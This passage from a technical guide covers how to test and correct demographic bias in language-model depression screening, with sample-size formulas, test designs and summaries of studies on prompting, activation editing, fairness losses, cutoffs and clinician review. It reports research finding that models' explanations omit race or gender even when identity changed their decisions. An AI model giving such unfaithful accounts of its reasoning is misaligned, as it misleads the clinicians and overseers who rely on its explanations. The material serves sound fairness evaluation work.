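Comparing two prompts requires a different calculation because the developer is testing whether the gap changed. The developer should run both prompts on the same interviews, so that most differences between people cancel out. If a new prompt changes the label for 10% of the depressed people in each group, detecting a 5-point change in the TPR gap would require about 630 depressed people per group. Using different people for each prompt would require about 2,000 depressed people per group for each prompt.

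### What counterfactual pairs save, and what they miss

Counterfactual pairs need fewer cases for the same reason. A person with severe symptoms has severe symptoms in both versions, so the comparison does not have to overcome the large differences between people. If a share c of the pairs flips and the net difference in the share flagged is d, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

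If the classification flips in 10% of pairs, about 310 cases are enough to detect a net difference of 5 points. Detecting the same gap by comparing separate groups took 1,090 people per group. If random changes raise the flip rate to 20% and the net difference stays the same, the number of cases needed doubles to about 620.

The test needs many different cases, not repeated runs of a few. Young and Matthews used only six cases, so the smallest p-value they could get from a case-level comparison was 2/64, or 0.031. No result could have remained significant after correction for seven identities, however many answers they collected.

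Pairs of transcripts that differ only in the speaker's stated identity can reveal whether the model reacts to identity. They can't detect the unequal errors that arise when groups describe depression differently, because both versions otherwise use the same words, and they don't show whether either label is correct. A developer therefore also needs real interviews with reference labels to measure the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

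### A test of all four prompts

Adding the missing fourth prompt, with the fairness instruction but no cue list, separates the effects of the two additions:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unguided and fairness instruction only | The instruction's effect on its own |
| Guided and ethically framed | The instruction's effect alongside the cue list |
| Unguided and guided | The cue list's effect on its own |
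| Fairness instruction only and ethically framed | The cue list's effect alongside the instruction |

The fairness instruction should be worded identically in both prompts that contain it. The model, labeled examples, output format and case order should also stay the same. A fifth prompt could replace the fairness instruction with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as a request to read the conversation carefully. If that sentence changes the labels as much as the fairness instruction does, the fairness instruction's effect may not come from its content.

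The developer should choose the main comparison and the measure of success before testing. For a screening tool, success might mean that the TPR gap shrinks by at least 5 points without TPR falling or FPR rising by more than 2 points in any group. A developer who is considering several wordings should choose among them on one set of cases and confirm the choice on another. Otherwise, the chosen wording may have scored best only by chance.

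Testing 310 cases under four prompts, with two identities, three kinds of cue and two runs each, would take 14,880 requests. Young and Matthews collected about 37,000 short answers from commercial services for less than $15. Full interviews would cost more because they are much longer, but finding enough labeled interviews is likely to be harder than paying for the requests.

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often when run through an online service than when run as a compressed copy on a local computer. The service, software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model version, provider or reasoning setting.

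The table lists what to run under each of the four prompts.

| Test | Cases | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by group | Real interviews with reference labels | TPR, FPR and balanced accuracy for each group | The TPR gap narrows because one group's TPR falls, or FPR rises |
| Clear cases | Interviews far above or below the cutoff, in counterfactual pairs | Labels for both versions | A label changes with the instruction or the identity |
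| Ambiguous cases | Interviews near the cutoff, in counterfactual pairs | Flip rate and direction, by race and gender together | Flips favor one group more than chance would explain |
| Identity cues | The same pairs with stated labels, several names and dialect | Direction of the difference for each cue | The direction changes with the cue, or one name explains the result |
| Noise floor | The ambiguous cases again, unchanged | Share of labels that change between runs | The instruction makes the labels less stable |
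| Refusals | Every case above | Refusals and unusable answers for each group | One group goes without a label more often |

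## Realistic settings and corrections outside the prompt

A test can also give false reassurance if its prompt is simpler than the one the finished classifier will use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, June 2025) showed this for hiring decisions. Models that treated candidates almost equally under a short prompt showed large gaps between groups when the prompt described the employer, even though it still contained a fairness instruction. A developer who finds such a gap can try corrections that do not depend on the prompt's wording, such as editing the model's internal representations, retraining the model or changing the classification cutoff.

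### When a realistic prompt brings the bias back

Karvonen and Marks gave language models more than 100 real résumés for information technology jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white woman or man. Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions: a one-line reminder that discrimination is illegal, the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity.

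They then added details about a real employer. For Meta, they added the job locations and the company's own description of its culture. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
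| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With a single instruction, the gap reached 14.9 points. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favored women. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not remove either bias.

In the published results, none of the four wordings of the fairness instruction reliably prevented the gaps. The results include no prompt without such an instruction, so they do not show whether the instructions reduced the gaps.

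Asking for a short explanation before the answer brought Gemini's racial gap in the Meta setting back to about zero. The gap returned, at about 7 points, when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With that rule and one of the instructions, GPT-4o recommended interviews for 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men.

Part of the explanation may be that the simple prompt made the decisions too easy. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with that prompt, so few were close to rejection. Adding the details about Meta lowered the acceptance rate from 87% to 40% for Mistral and from 86% to 54% for Gemma-3 12B, and these two models developed the largest racial gaps. Similarly, in the eating-disorder vignettes, identity affected the diagnosis only in ambiguous cases.

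### Features of a clinic's prompt that could act the same way

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a mental-health classifier, so what follows is an inference from hiring. A clinic's prompt would probably contain much more than a transcript and a question, and three likely additions resemble the ones that brought back the hiring gaps:

- Local guidelines add context, much as the company description did. They may also mention groups directly, for example by telling staff to watch for depression after childbirth, while the fairness instruction tells the model to disregard gender.
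- Limited places could lead a clinic to add a rule such as "refer only the most urgent 10%." When a model accepts few people, a gap of a few percentage points can mean that one group gets places at twice the rate of another.
- Long notes contain incidental clues to identity. When Karvonen and Marks left out names and added membership of a college alumni group, Mistral favored candidates from two historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. Long notes also contain irrelevant material, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) cites research in which typos and colorful language changed models' triage advice.

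A developer can check for these effects by running the same counterfactual pairs under the bare prompt and the clinic's full prompt, then comparing the direction of the flips.

The model's explanations cannot replace this test. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from settings with significant gaps and found none that mentioned race or gender. They closely examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable, but counted the same experience against "Todd Baker."

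In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found the same problem in a medical task. They strengthened an internal feature associated with Black patients in two Gemma 2 models. The share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other, but none of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

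### How much existing bias survives a debiasing prompt

In September 2025, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared models' bias before and after prompting. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was," and measured which occupation the model linked to the pronoun. For each of 40 occupations,

Selection bias = share of choices with a male pronoun − share of choices with a female pronoun

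The average absolute value of this difference is the model's overall bias. The researchers also correlated each occupation's bias in the model's ordinary next-word predictions with its bias after prompting. Without a debiasing prompt, the correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. The table shows how several debiasing prompts affected Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Overall bias | Correlation with existing bias | Accuracy |
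|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Fairness instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Explain stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 0.97 | 94.0% |
| Answer, then remove bias | 29.6% | 0.97 | 93.6% |
| Neutral placeholders, then original terms | 5.7% | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| State that most workers defy the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 | 96.0% |

Answering first and then removing bias made Llama slightly more biased. This weakens the case for the check-and-revise wording, which had the best results on mental-health posts. Neutral placeholders worked much better, but the correlation remained between 0.88 and 0.95 when the researchers used them with the other three models.

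The high correlations suggest that prompts rarely changed *which* occupations the model associated with women or men, but the size of the bias could still change. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. An ordinary prompt reduced Llama 3 70B's overall bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation was still 0.94.

On a separate question-answering task, correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. Neither task closely resembles diagnosis, and newer models may respond better to instructions.

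### Editing internal representations

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it at every layer. Information about race or gender often lies along a particular direction in these numbers. Karvonen and Marks neutralized it at each layer in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as white and Black applicants, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
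2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. When the model processes a real case, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The product v · u measures how far an activation lies along the direction. If the white average is 3 and the Black average is 1, the midpoint is 2, and every activation gets the value 2 along that direction but otherwise stays the same.

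The texts for the first step came from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. In the Meta setting, it reduced the average racial gap to 0.6 points or less in all four open models. It also reduced the gap from college affiliation to about 2 points or less.

Some failures don't show in these averages because gaps in opposite directions cancel across the four instructions. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favored women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it.

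The edit can also change the overall acceptance rate. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and less than 0.5 for the other two models.

Clinical results are less encouraging. Ahsan and Wallace used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into thousands of more interpretable features, and set the features related to race to zero. When they asked Gemma 2 2B to invent patients with cocaine abuse, this edit reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%, while a prompt against stereotypes reduced it only to 64%.

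They then tested five more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes. The edit had no effect on the racial difference in three tasks and reduced it only marginally in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four tasks but overcorrected in the fifth. Their models were small and their method differed from Karvonen and Marks's, so the results do not show that every edit would fail on clinical text.

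Information about race may be hard to remove from a model because it is spread out. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* found that changing a single layer of OLMo could reliably switch a patient's gender, but switching race worked better with changes to several layers at once. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also describes information about race and ethnicity as distributed within models. In clinical notes, this information may overlap with medical information that the model needs.

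Other studies of editing disagree about how well it works. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, editing beat prompting on every measure of dialect bias in six models, though the task was continuing a text rather than classifying it. *DSO* (2025), which proposes a new editing method, describes the bias reductions from earlier methods as modest and harmful to performance.

All these methods require access to the model's activations, so a developer needs a model with open weights.

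### Training with a fairness loss

A developer with the weights can also retrain the model. Training minimizes a loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Junias and colleagues tried two fairness losses on MentalRoBERTa. With Lₛ as the average loss for group s,

Worst-group loss = the largest Lₛ

Fairness-regularized loss = overall loss + λ × the largest difference |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| between two groups

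The researchers chose λ, the weight of the fairness penalty, from values between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the loss is 0.4 for women and 0.7 for men. The worst-group loss is 0.7, and training can lower it only by improving predictions for men. With λ at 0.4, the second method adds a penalty of 0.12, which training can reduce by improving predictions for men or by worsening those for women.

Each cell below gives TPR, derived FPR and balanced accuracy. The gender and race results come from separate runs.

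| Group | Standard loss | Worst-group loss | Fairness-regularized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.53 / 0.08 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Men | 0.39 / 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.32 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.65 / 0.56 |
| African American | 0.46 / 0.04 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.29 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.85 / 0.57 |
| Hispanic | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.31 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.58 |
| White | 0.71 / 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.33 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.84 / 0.57 |

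The worst-group loss is the better of the two. It narrowed the gender gap in true-positive rate from 0.14 to 0.08, and balanced accuracy held steady or improved for every group except white participants. But the model wrongly flagged about a third of people without depression, a much higher share than before in most groups. The large gain for Hispanic participants is based on only three people with depression.

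With the fairness-regularized loss, the model flagged almost everyone in the race runs. In the gender runs, its TPR was about 0.8, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of people without depression.

The comparison with the standard loss does not isolate the effect of either method. For the gender runs with a fairness loss, Junias and colleagues also balanced the data, using 19 people from each combination of gender and diagnosis. The precision figures imply that about half the people in those runs had depression, compared with fewer than a third in the standard runs. They imply a similar change for white participants in the race runs. Training on a higher share of people with depression can itself make a model flag people more often, so this change may explain part of the rise in both TPR and FPR.

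Without retraining, GPT-4o-mini with an unguided prompt and one example matched or beat the worst-group model's balanced accuracy for women and came close for men. Retraining therefore makes most sense for a developer who already has many labeled interviews and needs a small model that can run locally.

### Separate cutoffs by group

If a model gives a score, a developer can correct its output without access to the weights, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and average 64 for women with depression, 40 for women without it, 54 for men with depression and 30 for men without it. Within each of these four groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20.

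| | Women: TPR / FPR | Men: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 47 | 0.80 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.20 |
| Cutoffs of 52 for women and 42 for men | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.27 |

Using a separate cutoff for each group makes the adjustment that a fairness instruction can't specify. It also misses more depressed women, whose TPR drops from 0.80 to 0.73. TPR and FPR both match across groups here only because the score separates depressed people from others equally well in each group. If the score worked better for women, two simple cutoffs could equalize TPR or FPR at a useful level, but generally not both.

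This method requires knowing each person's group when the classifier makes its decision. Some people will not have disclosed it, and others will not fit the available categories. A man and a woman with the same score can also get different labels because of their gender, which some people would consider unfair and anti-discrimination law may restrict. Setting each cutoff requires far more labeled cases than DAIC-WOZ contains.

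Evidence from other fields is mixed. Junias and colleagues cite research on tabular data in which adjusting thresholds improved fairness and preserved performance. In *CAFP* (2026), a related output correction often made predictions less accurate and less stable.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections to the output of a college's dropout-prediction system, using 168,550 student records. It assumed that the college could not change the model, a constraint that a clinic renting a model would also face. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing disparities. Two favored groups that were already better off, because the versions tested used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

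Another kind of output correction does not require knowing each person's group once the system is in use. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions (2024)*, from Google DeepMind, used data that identified groups to train a small second model to adjust a language model's probabilities.

In a toxic-comment detection task, the false positive rate was initially 89% higher for comments in the Muslim group than for those in the Christian group. Prompts such as "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision" either left this gap large or narrowed it but lowered performance. The second model narrowed the gap without a severe loss of performance, but it requires access to the language model's probabilities, and the researchers did not test it on mental-health text.

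### Human review of borderline cases

A clinic can also have a clinician review cases with scores close to the cutoff. These are the cases where a model is least stable and identity can most easily change the answer, but the review can't correct mistakes on scores far from the cutoff. In the example with one cutoff of 47, suppose a clinician reviews every score from 37 to 57 and always reaches the right answer. The system would still miss 20% of depressed men and 9% of depressed women, because their scores fall below 37.

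The clinician would also have to review between 27% and 36% of the people in each group, whether or not they were depressed. A narrower range would save time but catch fewer mistakes. Extending the range lower for men would catch more of the men whose depression goes undetected, but this again requires knowing each person's gender.

Reviewers should form their own judgment from the transcript before they see the model's label and explanation. Otherwise, a plausible explanation that leaves out the influence of race or gender could persuade them to accept a biased label. Clinics should measure true and false positive rates for each group both before and after the review.

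| Correction | Requirements | Measured effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing representations | Open weights and contrasting texts about each group | Average racial gap in hiring fell from as much as 11.6 points to 0.6 or less | Had little effect on realistic clinical tasks in another study |
| Worst-group loss | Weights, labeled interviews and each participant's group | Gender gap in TPR fell from 0.14 to 0.08 | Wrongly flagged about a third of people without depression |
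| Fairness-regularized loss | Same as above | TPR of 0.98 to 1.00 in every racial group | Wrongly flagged about 84% of people without depression |
| Second model that adjusts probabilities | The model's probabilities and training data with group labels | Smaller gaps in false positives for toxic comments | Untested on mental-health text |
| Separate cutoffs | Scores, each person's group and many labeled cases | Mixed results for output corrections in other fields | Unreliable for small groups, and equal scores can get different labels |
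| Human review | Scores and clinicians' time | No published measurement of group gaps for this task | Leaves the model's confident mistakes in place |
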